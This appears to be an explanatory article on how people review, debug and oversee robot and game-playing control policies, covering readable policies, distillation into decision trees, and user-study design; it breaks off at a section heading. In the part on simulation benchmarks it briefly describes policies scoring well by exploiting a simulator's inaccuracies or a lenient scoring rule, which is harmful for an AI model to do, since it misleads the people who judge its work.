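# Human understanding of AI control policies: oversight, debugging and risk assessment before deployment

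## What a control policy is and what its reviewers must decide

A control policy is the rule by which a robot, a vehicle or a game-playing program picks its next action from what it observes. A thermostat has a simple one ("below 19 degrees, heating on"), while a warehouse robot's policy turns camera images into motor commands many times a second. Engineers can write simple policies by hand. For harder tasks they train the policy, usually as a neural network, which may work well but which nobody can read. Reviewers decide whether to release a policy, and they inspect it in order to approve, reject, repair or supervise it. Much research is based on the idea that they would do this better if the policy came in a form people can follow.

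### How training produces a policy

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual definitions of the field's basic terms. The state is the situation the agent is in, such as the angles and velocities of a robot's joints. An action is what the agent does next, which can be a choice from a list (left, right, jump) or a quantity such as a steering angle. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how desirable the step was. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end, and a rollout is the record of that run. Formally, the policy is a function π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Real agents often observe only part of the state. For example, a camera captures only what is in front of it.

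In a very small example from Santana, an agent stands on hard ground or on sand, and it can move or stay. Staying on the sand earns one point per step, because there is food there, and nothing else earns anything. Moving from hard ground reaches the sand with probability 0.8. The best policy is to move when on hard ground and stay when on sand. To compare policies, designers add up the rewards, usually multiplying them by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The total, called the return, is then R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a return of 10 starting from sand and about 8.8 starting from hard ground.

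Anyone can work out the answer in this example, but in reinforcement learning the training program has to find it by trial. The program runs the current policy, records rollouts, and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. People supply the reward but don't specify which actions are right.

The other common method is imitation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents its simplest form, behaviour cloning, as an ordinary fitting problem. The designer collects an expert's demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy and a measure of how far its actions differ from the expert's, and then fits the policy to the demonstrations. Behaviour cloning is known to suffer from covariate shift. A slightly wrong steering angle takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the policy has no example to match, and the errors compound. One remedy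 that Santana describes, dataset aggregation or DAgger, lets the learner drive and asks the expert for the correct action in the states the learner reaches.

A reviewer should know which method produced the policy. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour raised the reward, which may differ from what the designer intended. A policy trained by imitation has to extrapolate in any situation its demonstrations did not cover.

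### Reading a policy, or explaining one

The owner of a neural network can inspect every number in it. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed curve, and the last layer gives one score per available action. A modest network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four actions contains 4,996 weights and constants, which a reviewer could print on a few sheets of paper. But Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) point out in *STL* that the individual parameters either have no attached meaning or quickly lose it as one moves away from the input and output layers. The practical consequence, according to Quartey (2026) in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, is that learned policies provide "weak guarantees about what will happen and why".

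There are two ways round this. One is to use a policy that a person can read, such as a small decision tree, a formula, a rule list or a short program. The research literature calls this an interpretable policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete one for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has the speed to reach a flag on the right. The state is two numbers, position p and velocity v. The policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

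- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the valley floor, at p = −0.5 and rolling right at v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. Rolling left at the same speed, it gets 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and pushes left. In both cases the car pushes the way it is already going, but that rule of thumb fails at p = 0.3 and v = 0.01. There the car is climbing towards the flag at 0.5, the scores are 0.56, −0.47 and −0.09, and it pushes left, away from the flag. This could be a mistake or a sensible retreat for a longer run-up, depending on the shape of the hill, which the formulas don't include.

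The other way is to keep the network and add an explanation of it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls these post-hoc explanations and distinguishes them from transparency, which means some understanding of the mechanism itself. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image where changes would most affect the network's output. It holds only for that image, and Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. He also discusses a system that trains a second model to describe a game-playing agent's strategy in words, by matching explanations from human players. These descriptions may sound plausible without reflecting how the agent decides.

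So with an added explanation, the reviewer has to assess the policy, the explanation, and how well the two match. With a readable policy, the reviewer has to assess only the policy, provided that it is the one the robot runs. This condition is easy to overlook with distillation, which trains a small readable policy to imitate a large network. If the robot runs the small policy, the reviewer has read what it will do, but if the robot runs the network and the small policy is kept as documentation, the small policy is just another added explanation.

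A policy written as a tree or a program can still be hard to read. Lipton's test is simulatability, roughly whether a person can take the inputs and the parameters and step through the calculation in reasonable time. He distinguishes the work needed to compute a single action by hand from the size of the whole model, and the two can differ greatly. A balanced decision tree with 128 leaves needs only seven comparisons to reach any one action, but the whole tree contains 127. Lipton concludes that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Kohler and colleagues approximate both senses of simulatability by measuring how long a computer takes to compute one action and how large the written-out policy is. Trees were faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters.

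To explain why the robot turned left at 10:42, a reviewer only needs to work out one action. Checking a claim that it never turns left in front of a tram requires the reviewer to understand the whole policy, or to have a tool that can search it, because the claim covers every state.

### Four decisions at one crossing

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a secondary account, a city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, standing passengers fell, and the transport company said that up to nine people were injured. Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals.

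Anyone responsible for such a robot has four decisions to make about its policy, and they call for different knowledge.

Verification means checking a policy against its specification, the precise statement of what it must do or avoid. Suppose the specification says that the robot must not enter a crossing when its signal detector reports red. To verify this, the reviewer needs the exact wording and some way of covering all the states in which it applies. The robot in Tallinn might well have passed, since by the company's account it misread the light. Validation means checking whether the specification or the policy delivers what people actually want, which here is a robot that stays off the crossing when the light is red, whatever the detector reports. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification, which answers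 the question "Am I building the product right?", and validation, which answers "Am I building the right product?" NASA's systems engineering guidance puts verification tests in a controlled environment, where engineers can analyse failures, and validation tests under realistic or simulated conditions, to find out whether the product suits its typical users.

To find the cause of a fault, the reviewer needs the chain of events in one particular run: what the camera recorded, what the detector output, and which action followed. If Starship's explanation is right, an investigator who read only the crossing rule ("green, go; red, wait") would have missed the error, however readable the rule was, because the error occurred before the rule was applied.

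Reviewers must also decide whether a new version of a policy is better than the old one. Suppose the engineers retrain the detector on night-time images. The reviewer must compare the two policies at the junction where the old version failed and at the thousands of crossings it handled properly, because a detector that responds more cautiously to illuminated signs may also stop the vehicle at ordinary green lights. Understanding either version alone is not enough to make this comparison. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) also cites a well-documented bias towards assuming that updates are improvements.

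A remote operator watching several robots needs very little of the above to decide when to step in. While a robot is still on the kerb, the operator needs to know that it is about to go and that its reading of the light is doubtful. A full account of the policy that takes ten minutes to read is useless at that moment. Sometimes people can step in without understanding the policy at all. Starship, for example, rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

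In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) similarly distinguish between checking an agent before release, investigating its faults afterwards and overseeing it while it operates. They warn that an explanation designed to help a researcher debug an agent will not help an end user judge how far to trust it. A claim that a policy is understandable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decision the understanding is for.

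### The claim, and two reasons to doubt it

Most of what a reviewer knows about a policy before release comes from rollouts, and most rollouts are run in a simulator, a program that approximates how the world responds to the robot's actions and what its sensors would measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different policies face the same test. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), benchmarks are run in simulation because it is cheap and safe, modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, and an experiment can be repeated exactly, which is impossible with real robots.

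A reviewer can therefore usually get scores and recordings without reading the policy itself. The claim for readable policies is that a reviewer who also has the tree or program will make the four decisions more accurately, or sooner, than one who has only the scores and recordings. Kohler and colleagues list uses that researchers have already found for such policies, including formal verification and the detection of misaligned behaviour. These are real advantages, but verification is easier mainly because software can search a small tree faster than a large network, which does not show that a person looking at the tree understands it.

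People may not understand what they can read. Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults a series of rules in formal logic and asked whether each would guarantee that a team of simulated robots won a game of capture the flag. On average, participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. Half of the rules in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would be expected to do slightly better. The figure does not transfer directly to policies, because participants read specifications, which constrain behaviour, while policies produce it. But it does show that a precise notation cannot be presumed understandable. The same researchers reviewed 25 papers claiming that people could interpret formal specifications, and found none that had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Some work on policies also measures readability without testing it on readers. *Interpretable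 reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves in a tree as its measure, and acknowledges that controlled user studies are still necessary.

The other doubt is about the scores, and it applies to both readable and unreadable policies. Every simulator differs from the real world, which is known as the reality gap, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. The scoring rule can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated robot inserting a part, which counts as a success once the part reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. Reading the policy may expose some of these problems, such as a rule that needs a more precise measurement than any real sensor can provide. It cannot expose an error in something the policy does not contain,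 such as the slope of the hill, which is missing from the three MountainCar formulas. To find those errors, the reviewer needs evidence from the real world.

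## Putting a policy into readable form

Engineers can train a readable policy from the start, or they can train a neural network and then fit a readable copy to it. Most researchers take the second approach. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) shows that training a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning amounts to training an agent that sees only part of the state, which helps explain why direct training so often fails in practice. Either way, engineers first have to choose a form for the readable policy.

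### Trees, formulas, rules and programs

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each of which usually compares one quantity with a threshold. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft must land gently between two flags. In one state the craft is falling, with a vertical velocity of −0.58, and rotating slightly. The tree fires the main engine because vertical velocity is below −0.05, angular velocity is below 0.02 and vertical velocity is below −0.1. A reader can follow these three comparisons and see that the decision is sensible, because the craft is falling fast and the main engine slows it.

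An ordinary decision tree tests one quantity at a time, which is awkward when two quantities matter together. For example, the rule "brake if speed is high for the distance left" divides the possible states along a diagonal line, which an ordinary tree can only approximate in steps, using many tests. An oblique tree can represent the line with one test because it compares a weighted sum of several quantities with a threshold. The reader then has to judge the weights as well as the threshold.

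*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) uses oblique trees to decide when to repair bridges. Inspectors record what share of a bridge element is in each of four conditions, and the tree tests weighted sums of those shares. Bridge engineers already combine condition data this way. California's transport department, for example, calculates a health index and flags a bridge for major work when the index falls below 70.

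Moayyedi and Yang are among the few who train the tree directly. Network training relies on gradients, which measure how a slight change in each number would affect the result. This doesn't work with yes-or-no tests, because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes no decision. Moayyedi and Yang therefore begin with a "soft" tree, which sends each case down both branches with some probability. If z is the weighted sum minus the threshold, the probability of the right-hand branch is 1/(1 + exp(−z/T)), where T is called the temperature. With z = 0.1, that probability is 52% at T = 1 and over 99.99% at T = 0.01. They lower T gradually during training until the soft tree behaves almost like an ordinary one, then replace each probability with a yes-or-no test.

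They also penalise large weights during training, so many shrink to nearly zero. After training, they remove tests with no weights left and branches that no case can reach, such as one requiring x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 below a test that already requires x₁ + x₂ > 5. In their bridge-maintenance case, this left a single test, which performed about as well as a neural network.

A linear policy, such as the MountainCar one that Kohler and colleagues print, has no branches, only an easily calculated weighted sum for each action. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, pushing right scores (−0.763 × −0.5) + (8.237 × 0.02) + 0.054 = 0.600, more than either alternative. At the same position and velocity −0.02, pushing left scores highest. The car mostly pushes the way it is already moving, but a reader could work through fifty states correctly without noticing this.

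To find the pattern, the reader has to rearrange the formulas. Subtracting one score from the other shows that pushing left beats pushing right whenever v < 0.044p + 0.013. At position −0.5 the dividing line is a velocity of about −0.009, so the choice between left and right depends almost entirely on which way the car is moving. Higher up, its speed matters too. At 0.3, on the right-hand slope, the car gets a push to the right only if it is already moving right faster than about 0.027. At −1.0, on the left-hand slope, it gets a push to the left only if it is rolling left faster than 0.031. On both slopes, then, the policy sends a slowly climbing car back down for another run. Coasting wins only when the car is moving right fast, above about 0.067 near the valley floor. The inequality follows from the original formulas, but nothing in them would prompt a reader to derive it.

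A linear policy needs a separate score for each action. Qian and colleagues also tried using a single formula and rounding its output to get the action's number. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so an output halfway between left and right fires the main engine. The copies of the policy that used a single formula crashed the lander.

Rule lists look the most like ordinary instructions. The lecture slides *SAFE Reinforcement Learning* (Nowé, 2025) include this rule from a grid game: if cell (1, 5) holds a brick and cell (1, 0) holds a red coin, move right. Each rule is easy to read alone, but in an ordered list the computer uses the first rule that fits. The tenth rule therefore applies only when the first nine do not, so the reader has to keep all nine in mind.

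A program can combine all of these with named intermediate quantities and ordinary calculations. This gives the reader more to keep track of, but also lets them change more of the policy. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled networks into compact tree programs, then edited the programs to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games.

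Whatever form a policy is put into, the reader has to know what the inputs mean. Qian and colleagues also distilled a tree for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. On one of its paths, the agent takes action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. This path is as short as the LunarLander one, but F13, F7 and F11 are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen image, and nobody knows what they stand for. A reviewer can therefore follow the path without learning anything about how the agent treats ghosts.

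An input with a clear meaning can still confuse the reader. In a bachelor's thesis, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) trained trees whose inputs include the return the agent should still aim for. This target falls as rewards come in, so the same physical state can lead to different actions. In one series of runs with a simulated hopping robot, lowering the initial target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut the score from 113.5 to 58.6, with no change to the tree. To explain an action, a reviewer would have to reconstruct all the rewards the robot had received up to that point.

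### Copying a network into a tree

Distillation is imitation learning with the neural network as the expert. Unlike a human demonstrator, the network can label any number of states with the action it would take, and each label takes very little compute.

In behaviour cloning, engineers run the network, record each state and the action it chose, and fit a decision tree to the pairs. The copy suffers from covariate shift, just as a policy cloned from a person does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a copy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a run of T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to ten mistakes in 100 steps, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

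Two experiments show why more demonstrations may not help. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a steering policy trained on a person's laps kept driving the kart off the edge. Extra laps made no difference, because they were all much alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get past one from there.

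DAgger, which the same researchers introduced, supplies the missing examples by having the expert also label the states that the copy reaches. In the kart game, the copy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

DAgger treats every disagreement between copy and expert alike, although some hardly matter and others end the run. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, weight each state by how much a wrong action there would cost. They take the cost from the network's Q-function, its estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. The general method is called Q-DAgger, and the version for decision trees is VIPER. In outline:

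```
data = empty
driver = the network
repeat N times:
    run the driver for M episodes
    for every state visited:
        add (state, the action the network would take) to data
    sample = draw from data, favouring states with a large gap between
             the value of the network's action and that of the worst action
    tree = fit a decision tree to sample
    driver = tree
return the tree that did best in validation
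```

With one pass and no weighting, this loop is behaviour cloning. With many passes and no weighting, it is DAgger.

Bastani and colleagues construct a small problem to show the effect of the weighting. One policy disagrees with the expert on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, but its few errors prevent it from reaching any reward. Another policy disagrees on a share that does not shrink, yet it receives almost the maximum reward. Training that only counts disagreements selects the first policy.

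The weighting also makes trees smaller, probably because they contain fewer tests for states where the choice hardly matters. On the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees still do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Few reviewers would read all 384 tests in the 769-node tree.

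### Measuring readability without readers

To compare forms fairly, researchers need many policies for the same tasks and a common measure of readability. Trials with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues measured readability by computer instead. They used behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger to distil expert networks into about 40,000 policies of different forms and sizes, including linear formulas, trees and small neural networks.

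Before measuring anything, the researchers "unfolded" each policy into plain sequential code. A network layer normally takes one line of a program, which multiplies a whole table of weights by the inputs, and specialised software runs that line very fast. The unfolded version writes out every multiplication and addition. Without this step, a network could appear short and quick merely because a software library did its arithmetic.

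They then took their two stand-ins for simulatability, the time each program needed to choose an action and its size in bytes.

Trees take less time to work through than networks but are not always smaller, and counting their parts helps to explain why. A small network with four inputs, two layers of four neurons and two actions contains 50 numbers and uses all of them for every decision. A balanced tree with 16 tests and 17 leaves contains about as many, but needs only four or five comparisons for a decision. The tree's size still includes the branches that a given decision doesn't use.

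The best form also varied with the task. A network offered the best trade-off between readability and performance on LunarLander, while a tree did on Pong. No readable policy solved Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must fight, rescue divers and surface for air. By these measurements, an organisation that requires decision trees for everything would use a worse form for some tasks.

In a further experiment, Kohler and colleagues timed formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a policy meets a stated requirement. Verification took longer for more complex networks, which gives reviewers a practical reason to prefer simpler policies even if no one reads them. The experiment covered only networks, so it does not show how much time a tree would save.

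No person read any of the 40,000 policies, and measurements of running time and size miss much of what makes reading hard. A reader can be confused by a minus sign or by not knowing what F13 means, but neither affects how a computer runs the program. Renaming an input from "s3" to "vertical_speed" makes a program longer in bytes but easier to understand. The MountainCar formulas are small and fast to run, but neither measurement shows whether a reader would see the pattern in them. Time and size are useful for discarding policies that are hopelessly large, but trials with readers are needed to find out whether people understand the rest.

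### What a compact tree costs

The price of readability depends mostly on the task. The table compares networks with trees distilled from them, using each task's own scoring scale.

| Task | Source | Size of tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a cart) | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
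| HalfCheetah (make a two-legged robot run) | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| HalfCheetah | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* | at most 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (make a two-legged robot walk) | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* | at most 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| LunarLander | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* | at most 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 |

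A decision tree with a single test is enough for cart-pole. Trees for the running and walking robots, which have several joints to coordinate, lose roughly half the score even with a thousand leaves, far more than anyone would read. The two HalfCheetah results started from different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of tree size. On LunarLander the tree scored higher than the network it copied, possibly because the network had overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better.

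All these trees except the first are too big to read comfortably. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares three ways of pruning trees to make them smaller. One caps the depth. Another cuts off any branch in which nearly all the recorded cases lead to the same action. The method that did best in most tasks runs the policy, counts how often it reaches each node, and removes the nodes it visits least. It then runs the pruned policy and keeps the cut only if the score has fallen by no more than a set amount since the previous step and is still at or above an overall minimum. After every cut, a clean-up step merges neighbouring leaves that prescribe the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

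In the continuous version of LunarLander, where engine power varies smoothly, the tree began with 1,024 leaves and 90% of the network's score. At 116 leaves it had 52%, and at 32 leaves it was back up to 78%. Scores also varied widely within each measurement, with spreads of 90 to 165 points around averages of 138 to 237. Some of the recovery may therefore be luck, and a developer who picks the best-looking tree from such a series should test it again on fresh runs.

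Removing the least-visited nodes is also risky in a safety review. A branch that makes a delivery robot stop for a child running into the road may be used once in ten thousand trips. If no child appears in the test runs, removing the branch won't lower the score, and the method will accept the cut. The method keeps a log of accepted cuts, so a reviewer can go through it and ask what each deleted branch was for.

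Polenciuc measured how much performance trees lose when they are kept small enough that people could plausibly read them. He trained trees for nine tasks directly on recordings of simulated robots, without distillation, and compared them with an ensemble of 1,000 small trees voting together, which is as unreadable as a network. On a scale where 100 is a reference score for good performance, the ensemble averaged 76.8. Trees with no more than three levels or eight leaves averaged 8.0, and those with up to five levels or 32 leaves averaged 10.7. Only trees with no limit on leaves came close to the ensemble, at 63.6, and Polenciuc considers them too large to audit. These tasks are hard for a tree, and a distilled tree with good demonstrations in the states it reaches might do better.

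A good small tree may exist even when distillation produces a bad one. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that methods like VIPER produce poor policies when a tree cannot approximate the particular expert they copy. A quite different strategy might suit a small tree better. The bridge case, in which training a tree directly led to a single test, suggests that such a strategy is worth looking for.

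### Which policy has the reviewer read?

A readable copy of a policy differs from the original, and the usual measure of the difference is fidelity. Qian and colleagues define fidelity as the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. In one of their LunarLander experiments, a tree agreed with the network in 78% of states, and a linear policy with one score per action agreed in 73%. Despite its higher fidelity, the tree earned only 46% of the network's return, while the linear policy earned 198%.

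A fidelity figure is an average, usually over states that the original visits in ordinary runs. A copy with 99% fidelity might differ from the original only in harmless details, or in exactly the emergencies the reviewer cares about. The reviewer can't tell which from the figure alone. Bastani and colleagues found the same weakness in training that only counts disagreements.

A reviewer who approves a tree distilled from a network has not reviewed the network itself, which matters if the robot runs the network. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified Pong perfectly into a tree of 31 nodes that also played perfectly in tests. A formal check then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers note that they could not know whether it had others,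 because the check that worked on the tree did not cover the network. A reviewer relying on the tree would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network and learned nothing about any faults the network did have.

A printed tree can be a third policy, distinct from both the network and the full tree. Qian and colleagues print their LunarLander trees cut to a depth of three for legibility, but the returns they report belong to the full trees. Someone who judges the network from the printed tree and the reported score is combining facts about three policies.

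If the readable policy performs well enough, the simplest solution is to deploy it instead of the network. The team can then judge it by its own scores, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters. Any pruning or manual edit creates a new policy, which the team must test again. If only the network performs well enough to deploy, the readable copy can still suggest which situations to test. For example, when the tree does something odd near the edge of the screen, the reviewer can start the network from the same state and watch what it does. The reviewer should then approve or reject the network based on its own behaviour, and correcting the tree will not fix the network.

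## Testing whether a person understands a policy

Understanding varies from reader to reader, unlike a policy's size and running time, so measuring it requires asking people questions with known right answers. Researchers seldom do this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents included a study with users. Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers who do recruit people often just ask them how well they understood an explanation, then treat a good rating as proof that the explanation works.

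### From the decision to the question

A useful test starts from the decision that the person has to make. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, recommend a procedure from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The designer lists the person's goals, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information each decision requires. They sort that information into three levels:

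- Perception: what the system is doing or has done, including the inputs it received.
- Comprehension: why it acted that way, and what the action means for its goals.
- Projection: what it will do next, or would do in different circumstances.

An operator deciding whether to hold a delivery robot at the kerb has to know what colour the robot's detector reports, whether the robot is waiting for the light or for a pedestrian, and whether it is about to set off. To test such knowledge, Sanneman and Shah suggest an established technique that freezes a simulation at random moments, asks the person about the situation, and checks the answers against the simulator's record. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) uses this technique to find out which of these three levels of knowledge an explanation improves.

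A reviewer who reads a policy before release has more time than the operator and a broader question to settle. For the delivery robot, a tester might proceed like this:

1. Name the decision. The reviewer must approve or reject the policy for junctions with tram lines.
2. Choose a task that needs the same knowledge. Show the reviewer various junctions and ask whether the robot will enter the crossing, and what change would make it do the opposite.
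3. Work out what someone could score without understanding the policy, by guessing, by repeating the commonest answer or by assuming that the robot behaves sensibly.
4. Choose the states. Include rare ones in which a mistake could injure someone, and leave out any that the training material has already explained.
5. Record the reviewer's confidence and time for every answer, before revealing whether it was right.

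### Four tasks

Gyevnar and Towers compare four tasks for people who check or debug an agent. Most of them test projection, and none tests perception.

| Task | Question for the participant | Level | Main difficulty for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the agent do now? | Projection | The answer may be easy to guess, and a single action reveals little about a long run |
| Goal | Which of these goals is the agent pursuing? | Comprehension | Someone has to train a separate agent for each goal |
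| Sub-goal | What is the agent trying to do over the next few steps? | Comprehension and projection | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so they may have to label states by hand |
| Counterfactual | What change to the state would alter the action? | Projection | Finding the smallest such change can take a lot of computing |

The usual test is to ask people to predict the policy's next action. Qian and colleagues evaluate their readable policies this way. Participants see a state from an Atari game together with the policy, and work out the action by hand. A right answer shows that the person can carry out the policy's calculation, but as the MountainCar formulas illustrate, they can do that without seeing any pattern in it.

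Counterfactual questions are harder to answer by rote. For example, a tester could ask how fast the car must be moving at position 0.3 for the MountainCar policy to push right instead of left. Anyone who works this out has found part of the boundary between the two actions. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a person can change an input to a readable policy and trace the decision again, which nobody can do in their head with a neural network.

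Questions about goals suit validation because they can reveal that a policy is pursuing something its designers never wanted. A test for a robot like the one in Tallinn also needs questions about what the robot detects, because a participant could answer all four kinds of question about its crossing rule without knowing that its detector can misread a signal.

Asking participants to predict an agent's next action is pointless if the explanation they read states that action. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that three earlier studies had used the same cases for explanation and for testing. In their own experiment, on programs that classify film reviews and income records, they used different cases for each. Participants studied 16 examples and predicted the program's output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the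 same new cases again, so that any improvement would suggest the explanations had helped.

Those participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. A test for reviewers should let them consult the policy, since they can normally do so when reviewing, but operators should be tested from memory because they have no time to look anything up.

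Relying on a single task is also risky. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) recommends using several and cites research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

### What a person can score without understanding

Suppose a vehicle's policy goes straight in 95% of the states it meets and turns in the rest. A tester draws 200 states from its rollouts, 190 in which it goes straight and 10 in which it turns, and asks Ana and Ben to predict what it does in each. Ana answers "straight" every time and scores 95%. Ben spots all ten turns but wrongly predicts a turn in ten of the other states, so he also scores 95%. Ben has shown that he knows a lot about when the vehicle turns, while Ana has shown no such knowledge.

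Correcting for chance distinguishes Ana from Ben. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the person's accuracy and c is the expected accuracy if the person gave the same mix of answers without looking at the states. For Ana, c is 0.95 and kappa is 0. Ben answers "straight" 90% of the time and "turn" 10%, so c is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, and his kappa is 0.09/0.14, or 0.64.

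No correction can make up for states missing from the sample. A random sample of 200 states would probably include no rare emergencies, such as a child running into the road. The tester therefore has to oversample rare, consequential states, including them far more often than they occur. With 100 straight states and 100 turns, Ana's score falls to 50%, while Ben gets about 97% if his accuracy on each kind stays the same.

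To estimate accuracy in ordinary driving, the tester can weight each kind of state by how often it occurs. That brings Ana back to 95%, so the tester should also report accuracy on the turns separately. Participants also need to know that turns are oversampled, because someone who knows that turns are normally rare will otherwise sensibly favour answering "straight". Hase and Bansal also balanced their cases, and used a screening test to check that participants understood this.

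The study balanced cases the program got right against cases it got wrong, because a person could otherwise predict a fairly accurate program just by working out the correct answer. Similarly, a person could predict a vehicle's policy by working out what a careful driver would do. This fails when the policy does something a careful driver wouldn't, which is what a reviewer is looking for. If the tester knows of states where this happens, the test should include many of them.

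Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition without explanations, to measure how well people do with common sense alone. Before seeing any explanation, Hase and Bansal's participants were right on about 63% of the film reviews and 71% of the income records, while guessing at random would give 50%. Compared with those baselines, explanations clearly improved accuracy in only one of ten combinations of method and data, by 11 points. The study had just 32 students, so it could easily have missed smaller improvements.

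### Partial credit

When an agent has many possible actions, marking predictions right or wrong can hide most of what people know. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people watch an agent play an enlarged version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares and predict its next move four times. On those four predictions, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people named the right square. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, a tester can't tell whether one group's explanation was better than another's. Right-or-wrong scoring also treats someone who picked the agent's second-ranked square the same as someone who picked the thirteenth.

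Koujalgi and colleagues propose two ways to give partial credit, both based on the agent's own estimates of each move's value. Loss in value is the agent's estimate for the move it made minus its estimate for the move the person predicted. If those are 0.60 and 0.58, the person loses 0.02. Loss in rank is how many places apart the two moves are in the agent's ordering. When graded by rank, most participants did very well on the second and third predictions, which almost everyone had failed under right-or-wrong marking.

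*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) used the measure to compare two versions of an explanation in a study with 69 participants. Of the 17 predictions participants made, six showed noticeable differences between the versions when scored by loss in value, and one did when marked right or wrong. The newer version included a list of the five moves the agent had rated highest at its last turn, and over a third of the people who had the list commented that it was useful. In three of the six cases, though, the latest move had changed the game so much that the list was out of date, and people who had it were more likely to choose an obsolete move.

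In a safety review, partial credit of this kind could be misleading. If a robot's network rates "stop" and "go" almost equally at a crossing, a participant who predicts "stop" when the robot goes will lose almost no marks. It would be better to weight such an error by the harm it could cause. This scoring is also difficult to apply to a decision tree, which usually gives only an action and no estimates for the alternatives.

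### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

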